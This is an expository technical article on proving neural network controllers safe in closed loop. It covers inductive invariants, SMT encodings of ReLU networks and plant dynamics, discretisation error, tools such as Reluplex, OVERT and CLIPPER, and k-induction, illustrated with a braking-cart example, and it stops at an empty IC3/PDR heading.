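# Infinite-state model checking and bit-blasting for proving neural network controllers safe in closed loop

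## The safety question for a neural network in a feedback loop

A neural network controller steers a physical system, which control engineers call the plant. It takes measurements as input, such as a car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and returns a command, such as an acceleration. The controller and the plant form a closed loop because each reacts to the other's output. Developers usually train such networks through reinforcement learning or by having them imitate a conventional controller. The result is a large table of numerical weights, with no program logic that an inspector could follow. Formal verification tries to make up for this by proving mathematically that the closed loop never enters an unsafe state, such as a collision. In model checking, a branch of formal verification, a program automatically searches for such a proof or for a run of the system that ends in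 an unsafe state.

A digital controller acts at regular instants, separated by a fixed time called the control period. At each instant, sensors measure the state of the plant, a computer evaluates the network on the measurement, and the actuators apply the resulting command. They hold that command constant until the next instant, while the plant keeps moving. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve benchmark problems from a yearly comparison of verification tools for closed loops. In its cruise control problem, the control period is 0.1 seconds. A network with five layers of 20 neurons computes an acceleration from the set speed, the desired time gap, the car's own speed, the distance to the car ahead and the relative speed. Another problem uses a set of networks to advise a pilot once a second to climb, descend or carry on.

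Each layer of the network multiplies the previous layer's values by a fixed weight matrix W, adds a fixed vector b and applies a simple function σ to every entry, so z_new = σ(W·z_old + b). A common choice for σ is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. A feed-forward network, the usual kind in this field, stores nothing between instants, so its command depends only on the current measurement.

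### The loop as a transition system

Proving anything about the loop requires first describing the loop in logic. The standard form is a transition system, which consists of state variables, a formula Init for the possible initial states, and a formula Next that relates each state to its possible successors. For a variable x, x' denotes its value one step later. *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (Zhou and Tripakis, 2023) splits Next into two parts for a closed loop. One part requires the command a to equal the network's output on the state s, and the other relates s, a and the next state s' according to the plant's equations. The command doesn't need its own state variable because the current state determines it.

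Next is a relation, so one state may have several successors. This lets a model include gusts of wind or a driver ahead who may brake at any moment. In the pilot-advice benchmark, for instance, a pilot who receives the "clear of conflict" message may choose any of three vertical accelerations, and a safety proof has to cover all three.

The braking example is about the smallest closed loop with a network in it. A cart at position x moves with speed y towards a wall at position 1. It starts at x = 0 with y = 0.5. In each step it travels a distance equal to its speed, so x' = x + y. The network has a single neuron and commands a change of speed of −0.5·ReLU(y), which gives

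y' = y − 0.5·ReLU(y).

The network therefore halves the speed at every step as long as the cart rolls forward. If the cart rolled backward, ReLU(y) would be zero and the network would not change the speed.

| Step | Position x | Speed y | Gap to the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.875 | 0.0625 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.9375 | 0.03125 | 0.0625 |

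The gap is always twice the speed, so each step covers half of the remaining gap. After n steps the cart is at x = 1 − 1/2ⁿ. Over the real numbers, 1/2ⁿ is positive for every n, so the cart is short of the wall after every step. It also can't touch the wall during a step, because it moves at constant speed and its position stays between the step's two endpoints. The example adapts a system named Zeno, which *Property-Directed k-Induction* (Jovanović and Dutertre, 2016) uses to illustrate proof by induction. Zeno has the same start and the same rule for x, but it uses y' = y/2 where the braking example has a network.

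### Safety and inductive invariants

A state is reachable if some finite sequence of steps leads to it from an initial state. A safety property is a condition that every reachable state must satisfy, in this case x < 1. A condition that holds in all reachable states is called an invariant. Unbounded safety means that the safety property is an invariant, with no limit on the number of steps.

The braking example had a formula for the state after n steps. Controllers of practical size have no such formula, and they usually have infinitely many reachable states, so a proof has to avoid listing them. The proof instead uses an inductive invariant, which is a set of states, described by a formula Inv, that meets three conditions.

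1. Init ⟹ Inv: every initial state lies in the set.
2. Inv ∧ Next ⟹ Inv': no single step leads out of the set.
3. Inv ⟹ Safe: the set contains no unsafe state.

The first two conditions ensure that the system starts inside the set and never leaves it, so the set contains every reachable state. The third ensures that all these states are safe. Together, the conditions prove that the system is safe after any number of steps, even though each condition concerns at most one step.

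For the braking example, the formula "x < 1 and x + 2y ≤ 1" works. Jovanović and Dutertre give it for Zeno, and it still works with the network added. It holds at the start, where x + 2y is exactly 1, and it implies x < 1. For condition 2, if y ≥ 0, then x' + 2y' = (x + y) + y = x + 2y, which is still at most 1. The new position x + y is the average of x, which is below 1, and x + 2y, which is at most 1, so it is below 1. If y < 0, the cart is backing away at constant speed, and both x and x + 2y decrease. The safety property x < 1 alone fails condition 2 because it also allows a cart at 0.9 with speed 0.5, whose next position is 1.4.

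The hard part is finding the extra inequality. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues observe in *Verification modulo theories* (2023) that the set of reachable states is itself an inductive invariant, and the strongest one. Every safe system therefore has an invariant that proves it safe, though there may be none that a person or program can write down. Finding a suitable invariant automatically is typically undecidable, according to *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (2020), which means that no algorithm succeeds on every input. Tools therefore commonly search only among formulas of a particular shape.

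### Why weaker proofs leave the question open

Much of the work on verifying neural networks considers the network in isolation, which is called open-loop verification. It typically checks whether every input in one region leads to an output in another. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) compare formal methods in a table in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, and class only one of them as reasoning over more than a single decision. They warn that a controller can be robust at every step and still violate safety over a long run, because small errors compound.

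In the braking example, a verifier could prove that for every positive speed the network brakes by exactly half that speed. This theorem is true, but it doesn't show that the cart stops before the wall. If the cart starts at speed 0.6, its positions are 0.6, 0.9 and 1.05, so it hits the wall in the third step. Whether it stops in time depends on its initial speed and on how it moves, and neither appears in the theorem.

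ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is a well-known benchmark. An early prototype replaced its very large lookup table with 45 ReLU networks that choose between turning left, turning right and doing nothing. For years, researchers studied these networks using open-loop properties, such as the requirement to command a turn when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) tested the networks in closed loop, with one command per second. They made assumptions that favoured the system, including perfect sensors, advisories that take effect at once, and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. Their search still found near mid-air collisions, usually in less than a minute. In one of them, the aircraft was already moving clear of the intruder's path when the networks turned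 it back in.

Simulation is a poor substitute for such a search. Bak and Tran also simulated random encounters in batches of 1.5 million. When the aircraft started at the same altitude, a batch produced about 17 collisions on average, all with a fast intruder. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so nearly all batches produced no collisions, even though such collisions can occur.

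A proof about the closed loop may still cover only a fixed horizon. In the cruise control benchmark of Sasaki and colleagues, the car ahead brakes suddenly and the tools must show that no collision follows within 5 seconds, which is 50 control periods. This is a sensible check for one manoeuvre, but it does not cover the fifty-first period. Bounded model checking has the same limit. It writes out k copies of the Next formula and looks for a violation within those k steps, and Jovanović and Dutertre say it can find bugs but not prove properties. For a system with finitely many states, a large enough k would cover every reachable state, but the braking example enters a new state at every step, so no k is large enough.

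An engineer also cannot rely on intuition to choose a long enough horizon. Suppose training had left the network with a weight of 0.499 instead of 0.5. The cart then brakes slightly too weakly and hits the wall at step 9, so a check of the first eight steps would pass. With a weight of 0.4999, the collision comes at step 13. Smaller flaws take longer to cause a collision, so an engineer who doesn't already know the size of the flaw cannot know how many steps to check.

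### Solvers and the theories they decide

The three conditions on an invariant are logical statements, which programs can check automatically. The most basic such program is the SAT solver. It takes a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not", and decides whether some assignment of truth values makes the formula true. If so, the formula is satisfiable and the solver returns the assignment; otherwise it reports that the formula is unsatisfiable. To prove a claim, we use the solver to search for a counterexample. For condition 2, a counterexample is a state inside the set with a successor outside it. If the solver reports that none exists, the condition holds.

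An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver does the same for formulas that also involve numbers or other data. A theory fixes the meaning of symbols such as + and ≤. In the design that Cimatti and colleagues describe as the most popular, a SAT solver treats each inequality as a true-or-false variable and proposes which ones to make true. A second component, specialised in the theory, checks whether any numbers satisfy that selection. If none do, it returns a small subset of inequalities that conflict on their own, and the SAT solver rules out that combination and continues the search. In the braking example, the SAT solver chooses between y ≥ 0 and y < 0, and the theory component does the arithmetic within each case.

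Linear real arithmetic, or LRA, covers equations and inequalities in which variables are multiplied only by constants, and these can be combined with "and", "or" and "not". The *Logics* catalogue of SMT-LIB, the standard input language for SMT solvers, lists it as QF_LRA, where QF means that the formulas contain no "for all" or "there exists". Barrett, Tinelli and colleagues (2025), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, stress that SMT solvers calculate with exact numbers of any length. Rounding errors therefore cannot affect a proof, but the solvers are typically slower than tools that use floating-point approximations when most of the difficulty lies in the arithmetic. A ReLU network attached to a plant with linear equations can be expressed in LRA, and so can the braking example.

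Nonlinear real arithmetic, or NRA, also allows variables to multiply each other. The cruise control benchmark needs it because air drag grows with the square of the speed. NRA is still decidable, meaning that an algorithm exists that always finishes with the right answer, but its running time can grow doubly exponentially, roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ for a problem of size n. NRA does not include sines or exponentials, yet even the equations of a turning vehicle contain the sine and cosine of its heading.

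Bit-vectors are numbers stored in a fixed number of bits, as in a processor. With eight bits, the largest unsigned integer is 255, and 200 + 100 gives 44 because the sum overflows and wraps round. Bit-vectors can also represent fractions by convention. If the last four bits count sixteenths, the integer 12 stands for 0.75, and no value between 0 and 1/16 can be represented. Switching from real numbers to bit-vectors can change the answer to a question. Barrett and colleagues use a solver to check whether an even 32-bit integer multiplied by another 32-bit integer can give 1, and find that it cannot, although 2 times 0.5 is 1 over the reals. Solvers commonly decide bit-vector formulas by bit-blasting, which means they replace every addition, multiplication and comparison with the Boolean gates a chip would use for it, and pass the resulting circuit to a SAT solver.

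### Two routes to an unbounded proof

An engineer who wants a proof for unlimited time can thus keep the numbers exact or limit them to a fixed width. On the exact route, position, speed and every value inside the network are real numbers, and an SMT-based model checker such as nuXmv or Sally searches for an inductive invariant in real arithmetic. On the fixed-width route, every quantity becomes a bit-vector, and the whole loop, including the plant, becomes a digital circuit with finitely many states. Chip designers built hardware model checkers for such circuits. *The rIC3 Hardware Model Checker* (2025) describes a recent one. Some of these tools accept bit-vector operations directly, while others accept only single gates. For the 2025 hardware model checking competition, the organisers translated a set of bit-vector problems into gate-level circuits so that gate-level tools could attempt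 them too (HWMCC, 2025). Both routes use largely the same algorithms, above all k-induction and IC3/PDR, which were developed for hardware verification and which SMT researchers later extended to real numbers. The verdicts can differ, however. The braking example is safe over the reals, but the cart's speed soon becomes too small for any fixed-width format to represent, and depending on how the controller rounds, the cart may then hit the wall.

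## Writing the network and the plant as formulas over real numbers

On the exact route, Init is usually a few inequalities on the starting state. Next is harder to write because it must describe the whole network and everything the plant does in one control period. Linear arithmetic can represent a ReLU network exactly. Translating most plants into a formula introduces some error, and a proof then applies to the physical system only if the formula also bounds that error.

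### The network

The weights and added constants of each layer give linear equations, and only the ReLUs need anything more. For a unit with input z and output r, the formula lists two cases:

(z ≥ 0 ∧ r = z) ∨ (z < 0 ∧ r = 0).

In the braking example, z is the speed y, and Next joins this formula to x' = x + y and y' = y − 0.5·r. A larger network has one such pair of cases for every unit.

The formula represents the network's weights exactly, because a floating-point number is a whole number multiplied or divided by a power of two, and is therefore a fraction. For example, single precision stores 0.1 as 13421773/134217728, and the formula uses that fraction. The formula therefore describes the function that the stored weights define, evaluated without rounding. A running controller rounds its intermediate values, so a separate argument must account for the difference.

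A ReLU formula can fail at the boundary between its two cases. Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, write the ReLU as two equivalences: r = z if and only if z > 0, and r = 0 if and only if z ≤ 0. At z = 0 the first rules out r = 0 and the second requires it, so no output exists. Replacing "if and only if" with "if" repairs the formula, and their theorems still hold. In a transition system, the same error would leave a stationary cart with no next state. A model checker would then miss every unsafe run that passes through such a state and could declare an unsafe system safe.

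Consider a controller with 4 inputs, two hidden layers of 64 units and 1 output. It has 4,416 weights, not counting biases, and 128 ReLUs. Each ReLU is either active (z ≥ 0) or inactive, and an activation pattern specifies the state of all 128. Within one pattern the network is linear and easy to check, but there are 2¹²⁸ patterns, about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Over k steps the formula has k times as many ReLUs, which would be 6,400 for a network of this size over the 50 control periods of the cruise control benchmark.

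Most of these patterns can never occur. Each first-layer unit switches along a flat boundary in the four-dimensional input space, and 64 such boundaries cut the space into at most 679,121 pieces. The second layer can cut each piece into at most 679,121 more, which leaves at most about 4.6 × 10¹¹ patterns, still far too many to check one by one. A solver also starts without a list of the possible patterns, so it can discard an impossible one only after deriving a contradiction from it.

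### From Reluplex to current verifiers

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed in *Reluplex* that an SMT solver performs poorly when its SAT component has to choose between the two cases of every ReLU, and they introduced an algorithm that postpones the choice. Reluplex extends the simplex method, which looks for a solution to a set of linear inequalities by keeping a trial value for every variable and repairing violated bounds one at a time. Each unit has one variable for its input and one for its output, and their trial values may temporarily violate the ReLU relation. The algorithm repairs a violating pair by changing one of the two values. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only when the same pair has needed five repairs.

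Reluplex tightens the bounds on its variables as it runs. If the bounds imply that a unit's input is positive, the unit is active and needs no split. The only ReLU in the braking example needs no split once the solver has established that the speed lies between 0 and 0.5 and is not zero. In the ACAS Xu networks, which have 300 ReLUs each, Reluplex often had to split only about 10% of the units.

Katz and colleagues tested solvers on eight simple queries about two of these networks, with a four-hour limit. The SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, and Yices and MathSat solved two each. Reluplex solved all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. All eight queries had solutions, and proving that no solution exists took much longer. Reluplex proved one property this way for 41 networks, averaging more than two and a half hours per network, and ran out of time on four others.

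Katz and colleagues blame the SMT solvers' poor results on their lack of direct support for ReLUs and their use of exact arithmetic. Reluplex instead uses floating-point arithmetic. It periodically measures the accumulated rounding error and rebuilds its equations when the error exceeds 10⁻⁶, but its designers say this procedure does not guarantee a correct answer.

Reluplex is now mainly of historical interest. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranks seven current tools, with α,β-CROWN first. α,β-CROWN starts with two linear bounds for each ReLU instead of two cases. For example, if z lies between −1 and 1, then r is at least 0 and at most (z + 1)/2. The tool carries these bounds through the network on a graphics processor to obtain linear bounds on the output. If these are too loose to settle the question,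 it uses branch and bound: it divides the problem, either by cutting the input region or by fixing one unit as active in one part and inactive in the other, and bounds each part again.

NeuralSAT, which came second, combines bounds on the network with the clause learning of a SAT solver, so it keeps the architecture of an SMT solver but replaces the part that does the arithmetic. The largest network in the competition's benchmarks is an image classifier with 138 million parameters, while a typical controller has a few thousand, so size alone rarely makes a single evaluation of a controller hard to verify. The difficulty comes from chaining many evaluations, with the plant between them.

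### Sigmoid and tanh

Some controllers use smooth functions instead of ReLU, usually the sigmoid σ(z) = eᶻ/(eᶻ + 1) or tanh. Neither has an exact form in LRA or NRA, because these theories can define only functions that satisfy some polynomial equation on each of finitely many pieces, and the exponential satisfies none. Isac and colleagues prove that deciding all verification questions for such networks is as hard as determining whether real arithmetic with the exponential function is decidable, a problem that Alfred Tarski posed in the 1950s and that was still open when they wrote.

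In practice, one can either keep the exponential in the formula and use a solver that reasons about it approximately, or enclose the smooth function between piecewise-linear ones. For instance, with two line segments on each side of zero, an upper bound for tanh on the interval from −1.571 to 1.571 follows the line r = z from 0 to 0.794. At z = 0.794, tanh is about 0.661, so the model allows outputs up to 0.13 too high there. More segments would narrow the gap.

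### Plants with an exact formula

Some plant models are discrete-time update rules, like the one for the braking cart. LRA can exactly express a linear rule with rational coefficients, or a rule that switches between several such linear rules. NRA can express a polynomial rule.

Physics usually supplies differential equations, however, and someone has to derive the update rule from them. For a linear plant ẋ = A·x + B·u, where the dot denotes the rate of change and the actuator holds the command u for a period T, the exact rule is

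x(T) = e^{AT}·x(0) + (∫₀ᵀ e^{As} ds)·B·u, with e^{AT} = I + AT + (AT)²/2! + (AT)³/3! + …

For some matrices A, the series ends after a few terms because all higher powers of A are zero. One example is a cart with position x, speed v and commanded acceleration a. Its exact rule is x' = x + T·v + (T²/2)·a and v' = v + T·a, and with T = 0.1 all the coefficients are rational.

Usually the series goes on for ever. In the cruise control benchmark, the car's acceleration a follows the command u with a lag. Without air drag, the equation is ȧ = −2a + 2u, and over a period of 0.1 seconds the exact rule is

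a' = e^{−0.2}·a + (1 − e^{−0.2})·u.

The number e^{−0.2} is about 0.81873. It is irrational, and no polynomial equation with rational coefficients has it as a solution, so even NRA cannot express it. The same is true for any nonzero rational decay rate. A plant that oscillates introduces sines and cosines of the period, which NRA cannot express either.

Cimatti, Mover and Tonetta, in *Quantifier-free encoding of invariants for hybrid systems*, replace the exponential with a new variable for some plants of this kind, which turns the rule into a polynomial. This works when the motion may last for any length of time, but the model no longer tracks elapsed time, because recovering it from the new variable would take a logarithm. A sampled controller acts after exactly T seconds, so its model must relate the new variable to elapsed time.

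### What discretisation leaves out

Engineers often discretise the equation instead of using the exact rule. Euler's method assumes that the rate of change at the start of the period lasts the whole period, which gives x' = x + T·ẋ. For the lagging acceleration, it gives a' = 0.8·a + 0.2·u, with 0.8 in place of 0.81873. With the command at zero, the true acceleration falls to 13.5% of its initial value after one second, but in the Euler model it falls to 10.7%. The classical Runge-Kutta method evaluates the rate of change four times per step and gives 0.818733, which is wrong only in the sixth decimal place. But for a nonlinear plant it makes the formula much longer, and it still provides no bound on its error.

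A safety proof for the discretised loop therefore applies to a different system, which may brake a little harder or turn a little sooner than the real one. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021) warn in *OVERT* that a discretised system is fundamentally different from its continuous original, so they do not compare their tool with continuous-time tools.

Discretisation also ignores what happens between samples, even when the update rule is exact. Suppose a cart at position 0.9 rolls towards a wall at 1 with speed 0.5, while the brakes apply an acceleration of −1 for one second. The update rule puts the cart back at 0.9 after that second, rolling away from the wall. Both samples look safe, but the cart would have reached 1.025 halfway through, so it hits the wall after about 0.28 seconds.

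A complete formula would require that, for every moment in the period, the position is below 1. Most SMT solvers handle "for every" conditions badly, so Cimatti and colleagues instead require that the condition holds at both ends of a stretch of motion and that the monitored quantity only rises or only falls in between. The solver may split the motion at a turning point, which for the cart is the moment it stops. The position there is 1.025, which violates the condition. For polynomial motion, this method removes all "for every" conditions from the formula. However, the resulting formulas are nonlinear, and the solvers they tried could not handle large problems.

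### Bounding the error

A simpler repair keeps the plant linear and adds an error term. Rounding the coefficients of the lag to five decimals gives

a' = 0.81873·a + 0.18127·u + w, with −0.00002 ≤ w ≤ 0.00002.

If a and u stay between −10 and 10 m/s², the true next value always lies within this range. Next allows every w in the interval, so a proof covers the exact motion at the sampling instants, and the formula is again in LRA. The bound on w depends on the range of a and u, so the invariant must also state that a and u stay within their range.

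Euler's method can also include an error term. By Taylor's theorem, its error in one step is at most T²/2 times the largest second derivative. For the lag, this bound is 0.4 m/s², compared with 0.00002 m/s² for the rounded exact rule. A verifier that must allow for an error of 0.4 m/s² in every step may well fail to prove a safe system safe. For linear plants, it is therefore better to compute the matrix exponential first and round it afterwards.

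A similar estimate bounds the motion between samples. A quantity can rise above the straight line between two samples by at most T²/8 times its largest second derivative. In the example with the wall, this bound is 0.125, which is the amount by which the cart overshot its two endpoints. A proof that the sampled position always stays below 0.875 would therefore rule out a collision at any moment. With a period of 0.1 seconds and accelerations up to 10 m/s², the margin shrinks to 1.25 centimetres, which is easily small enough for cruise control.

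Nonlinear plants rarely have an exact rule to round, so a program can instead compute a set that contains the plant's whole motion during a sampling period. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) alternates between bounding the network's command at the sampling instant and enclosing all the states that the plant can pass through while that command holds. Such an enclosure accounts for both the discretisation error and the motion between samples.

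### OVERT's piecewise-linear bounds

Sidrane and colleagues start from a discrete-time model and remove its nonlinear functions. First they introduce auxiliary variables until every nonlinear function has a single argument. The expression sin(x² + y − log z), for example, becomes p = x², q = log z, s = p + y − q and t = sin s. A product has two arguments, so they shift both factors into a positive range and use x·y = exp(log x + log y). Then they replace each nonlinear equation with two inequalities that give piecewise-linear lower and upper bounds.

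Where a function curves upward, straight lines between points on its graph lie above it and tangents lie below it. Where it curves downward, the roles swap. OVERT places the break points so that the area between function and bound is as small as possible. For the upper bound of an upward-curving function f, each inner break point xᵢ then satisfies

f'(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁),

where f' is the slope of f. For the air drag in the cruise control benchmark, f(v) = v², and the condition becomes 2xᵢ = xᵢ₊₁ + xᵢ₋₁, so equal spacing is best. With four pieces for speeds from 0 to 40 m/s, the inner break points are 10, 20 and 30. On the first piece, v² lies between the tangent 10v − 25 and the line 10v. The version of the benchmark that Sidrane and colleagues use multiplies v² by 0.0002, so this leaves an uncertainty of only 0.005 in the equation for the acceleration, and the plant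 fits LRA.

The new model allows every run of the old one and some extra runs. A proof that the new model is safe therefore also holds for the old one, but a counterexample may be spurious, meaning that it is possible only because the bounds are loose. Using more pieces tightens the bounds but gives the solver more cases to check.

The bounds also hold only on an interval chosen in advance. OVERT computes the possible states after each step, then computes new bounds for the next step. A model checker that searches for an inductive invariant can't do this because it uses the same Next formula for every step. Its bounds must hold across the whole operating region, so they need more pieces for the same precision.

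For the solving, OVERT uses a mixed-integer program, a set of linear inequalities in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a ReLU's input z is known to lie between l < 0 and u > 0, a variable b that is either 0 or 1 can select its case:

r ≥ 0, r ≥ z, r ≤ u·b, r ≤ z − l·(1 − b).

Setting b = 1 forces r = z, and b = 0 forces r = 0. An optimisation program then searches for an unsafe run of fixed length. Sidrane and colleagues compared this method, OVERT, with dReal, a solver that accepts nonlinear functions directly. For 25 steps of a pendulum, dReal found no answer in 12 hours, while OVERT took 77 seconds. For 15 steps of a cart with a rotating weight inside, dReal took three and a half hours and OVERT took 79 seconds. OVERT's running time depended much more on the binary variables of the network than on those of the plant.

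Two later tools build on these bounds. Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, extend them to functions of several variables in a tool named OvertPoly. CLIPPER, which Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, introduce, drops the mixed-integer program. It treats all the steps of the loop as one large network and applies the branch and bound of current network verifiers, splitting ReLUs and refining the plant's bounds as needed. Their timings for proving three benchmarks show how much this gains:

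| Benchmark | Steps | OVERT | OvertPoly | CLIPPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 111 s | 12 s | 0.5 s |
| Cart with rotating weight | 20 | 984 s | 562 s | 0.7 s |
| Car steering to a goal | 50 | 16,348 s | 3,941 s | 79.1 s |

All these proofs cover a fixed number of steps of an Euler model. OvertPoly's definition of a plant includes an error term that could absorb the discretisation error, but in the car example the term allows a small disturbance of the speed and none of the position. With constant commands, Euler's method computes the car's speed and heading exactly, so its error is all in the position.

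### An early attempt to encode everything

In 2015, Scheibler, Winterer and colleagues took a more direct approach and left the exponentials and cosines in the formula. *Towards Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* describes their attempt to verify a controller for the cart-pole system, a standard exercise in which a cart moves along a rail to balance a pole hinged on top of it. The controller is a sigmoid network with two hidden layers that takes as input the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity, and outputs the force on the cart.

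They used iSAT3, an SMT solver that calculates with intervals. It breaks every formula into constraints with a single operation, such as h = x + y, and uses them to shrink the intervals of the variables. If h lies in [1, 9], x in [1, 3] and y in [4, 10], the sum lies in [5, 13], so h must lie in [5, 9] and y can be at most 8. When no interval shrinks further, the solver splits one in two and examines each part. If an interval becomes empty, that part has no solution. The solver rounds all intervals outward, so rounding never removes a solution. But it may end with a small box of values and be unable to confirm or exclude a solution inside it.

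iSAT3 does not accept differential equations, so the team translated the simulator that had served to train the network. The simulator covers each 20-millisecond step with ten Runge-Kutta iterations, each of which evaluates the equations of motion four times. iSAT3 has no loops either, so they wrote out all ten iterations and arrived at more than 400 constraints. Nothing in the formula bounds the Runge-Kutta error, which means that any proof concerns the simulator and not the physical cart.

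Bounded model checking made almost no progress on this plain encoding. The team then added five functions to the solver, four for the next values of the state variables and one for the network's output. Each function computes its result directly, so the formula no longer contains the intermediate quantities. They tested both versions on a simple property, which mostly requires reasoning forward from a range of starting states, and on a harder one, which also requires reasoning backward from a set of target states. Each run was limited to 15 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory.

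| Property | Steps | Plain encoding | Dedicated functions | Precision with dedicated functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 660 s | 0.40 s | standard double |
| Simple | 4 | out of time | 0.43 s | standard double |
| Simple | 10 | out of memory | 0.70 s | 64 bits |
| Simple | 100 | out of memory | 5.94 s | 128 bits |
| Simple | 500 | out of memory | 75.32 s | 1,024 bits |
| Harder | 2 | 78 s | 0.48 s | standard double |
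| Harder | 10 | out of time | 1.74 s | standard double |

The plain encoding reached 60 milliseconds of physical time, and the dedicated functions reached 10 seconds. Both versions express the same mathematics, so the difference comes from the encoding. At three steps, the plain version had 187,804 solver variables and the other had 361. Scheibler and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. The solver ignores very small improvements to an interval, to avoid endless sequences of them, and with hundreds of intermediate quantities the lost precision adds up. It also updates these quantities in an unfavourable order and recomputes many of them repeatedly.

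The last column of the table reflects a different problem, the growth of the intervals. In the braking example, suppose the speed y lies between 0.4 and 0.5. The network halves it, so the next speed lies between 0.2 and 0.25. An interval solver that evaluates y − 0.5·r treats y and r as independent, although they are equal here, and gets 0.15 to 0.3. The computed interval is 1.5 times as wide as the original, when it should be half as wide.

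With that growth factor, an initial uncertainty of 2⁻⁵³, about the precision of a standard double, reaches 1 after some 90 steps. Numbers with 1,024 bits would delay this to about 1,750 steps. Extra bits therefore help when the starting state is known almost exactly, but not when it can lie anywhere in a wide range, because an initial width of 0.1 exceeds 5 after ten steps at any precision. Bound propagation of the kind used in α,β-CROWN and CLIPPER reduces this growth because it expresses each quantity as a linear function of the inputs and so accounts for y and r moving together.

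Scheibler and colleagues concluded that their method could handle only short horizons and very basic properties, and named Lyapunov's stability theory as an alternative. A Lyapunov function assigns each state a number that decreases along every run until the system reaches its target. The states whose number is below a given value therefore form an inductive invariant, and the solver only has to check the change from each state, without unrolling. Later work has taken this approach. Abate (2025), in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*, trains neural networks on sampled behaviour to serve as such certificates, then uses SMT queries to prove that they hold everywhere. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trains the controller and its Lyapunov function together, checks them with an interval-based SMT solver, and resumes training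 if the check fails. The check excludes a small ball around the target, which is handled by a separate argument. The interval solver is prone to failure near the edge of that ball, so the choice of radius matters.

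## k-induction and IC3/PDR over linear real arithmetic

A Lyapunov function supplies an inductive invariant, but somebody has to design or train it. Model checkers instead take Init, Next and the safety property as formulas and search for a proof without that help, usually by k-induction or IC3/PDR. The braking example is a good first test because its formulas are all linear, its network has a single neuron, and two inequalities are enough for an invariant. However, k-induction never succeeds on it, and IC3/PDR succeeds only if the solver happens to return the right inequality.

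### k-induction

Ordinary induction assumes that one state is safe and checks that its successors are safe too. k-induction assumes k safe states in a row. For a given k, the base case covers the first k states of every run:

Init(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Next(sⱼ₋₁, sⱼ) ⟹ Safe(sⱼ), for j = 0, 1, …, k − 1.

The step case may start in any safe state, whether or not the system can reach it:

Safe(s₀) ∧ Next(s₀, s₁) ∧ Safe(s₁) ∧ … ∧ Safe(sₖ₋₁) ∧ Next(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ⟹ Safe(sₖ).

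If the base case and the step case both hold, no run can contain a first unsafe state, because the base case rules one out among the first k states and the step case rules one out after k safe states. An SMT solver checks both formulas. A counterexample to the base case is a real run that reaches an unsafe state, but a counterexample to the step case is inconclusive because the system may never reach the state where it starts. In that case, the algorithm raises k by one and tries again.

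Jovanović and Dutertre give a small system whose safety property can be proved by k-induction with k = 2 but not with k = 1. A value x follows a signal y according to x' = 0.6x + 0.4y, and the next y may be any number strictly between −1 and 1. Both start at 0, and the safety property is |x| < 1. The step case fails for k = 1 because nothing restricts y in the first state. For example, x = 0 and y = 10 lead to x' = 4. The step case holds for k = 2 because the second state comes out of a step, so its y lies between −1 and 1. Its x is also in that range by assumption, and the next x is a weighted average of the two. Adding |y| < 1 to the property would make the step case hold for k = 1 as well.

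Over linear real arithmetic (LRA), ordinary induction with a suitable invariant can prove any property that k-induction can, as Dutertre, Jonanovic and Navas (2018) point out in *Advanced Symbolic Analysis Tools for Fault-Tolerant Integrated Distributed Systems*. If a property passes the k-induction test for some k, the safe states from which every execution stays safe for the next k − 1 steps form an inductive invariant. Because LRA allows quantifier elimination, a program can express this invariant as a quantifier-free formula. That formula may be very long, but k-induction avoids constructing it.

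### Why no k is large enough for the braking example

From a state with positive speed y, the cart covers a distance of y, then y/2, then y/4, so after j steps it is at x + 2y(1 − 2⁻ʲ). Choose any k and any positive y, and start the step case at

x = 1 − 2y(1 − 2⁻ᵏ).

After k steps the cart is at 1, where it touches the wall. At every earlier step j it is at 1 − 2y(2⁻ʲ − 2⁻ᵏ), which is less than 1. The step case therefore has a counterexample for every k. For instance, with k = 3 and y = 0.1, the cart starts at 0.825 and moves to 0.925, 0.975 and then 1.

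The real cart never enters such a state, because x + 2y is exactly 1 in every reachable state, while here it is 1 + 2y·2⁻ᵏ, slightly more. The step case only assumes x < 1, which does not constrain speed. Adding plausible ranges for position and speed doesn't help, because y can be arbitrarily small. The counterexample can therefore start just in front of the wall at very low speed, and any range that admits the cart's reachable states near the wall also admits this one.

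The standard remedy for finite systems is to require that the states s₀ to sₖ all differ. This keeps the proof sound, because the shortest run into an unsafe state never visits the same state twice. If the system has N states, no sequence contains N + 1 different ones, so the step case must hold by k = N, and k-induction eventually proves every safe system safe. There is no such N over the reals, because the number of possible states is infinite. In the braking example, the speed halves at every step, so the states in the counterexample already differ and the solver can return the same sequence despite the extra requirement.

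*Interpolating Strong Induction* (Govind V K, Vizel and colleagues, 2019) states that properties are rarely k-inductive without strengthening, and that even when a strengthened version is k-inductive, there is no effective strategy for guessing k. It adds that methods that compute the strengthening themselves have mostly displaced k-induction. The most successful of these is IC3/PDR.

### IC3/PDR

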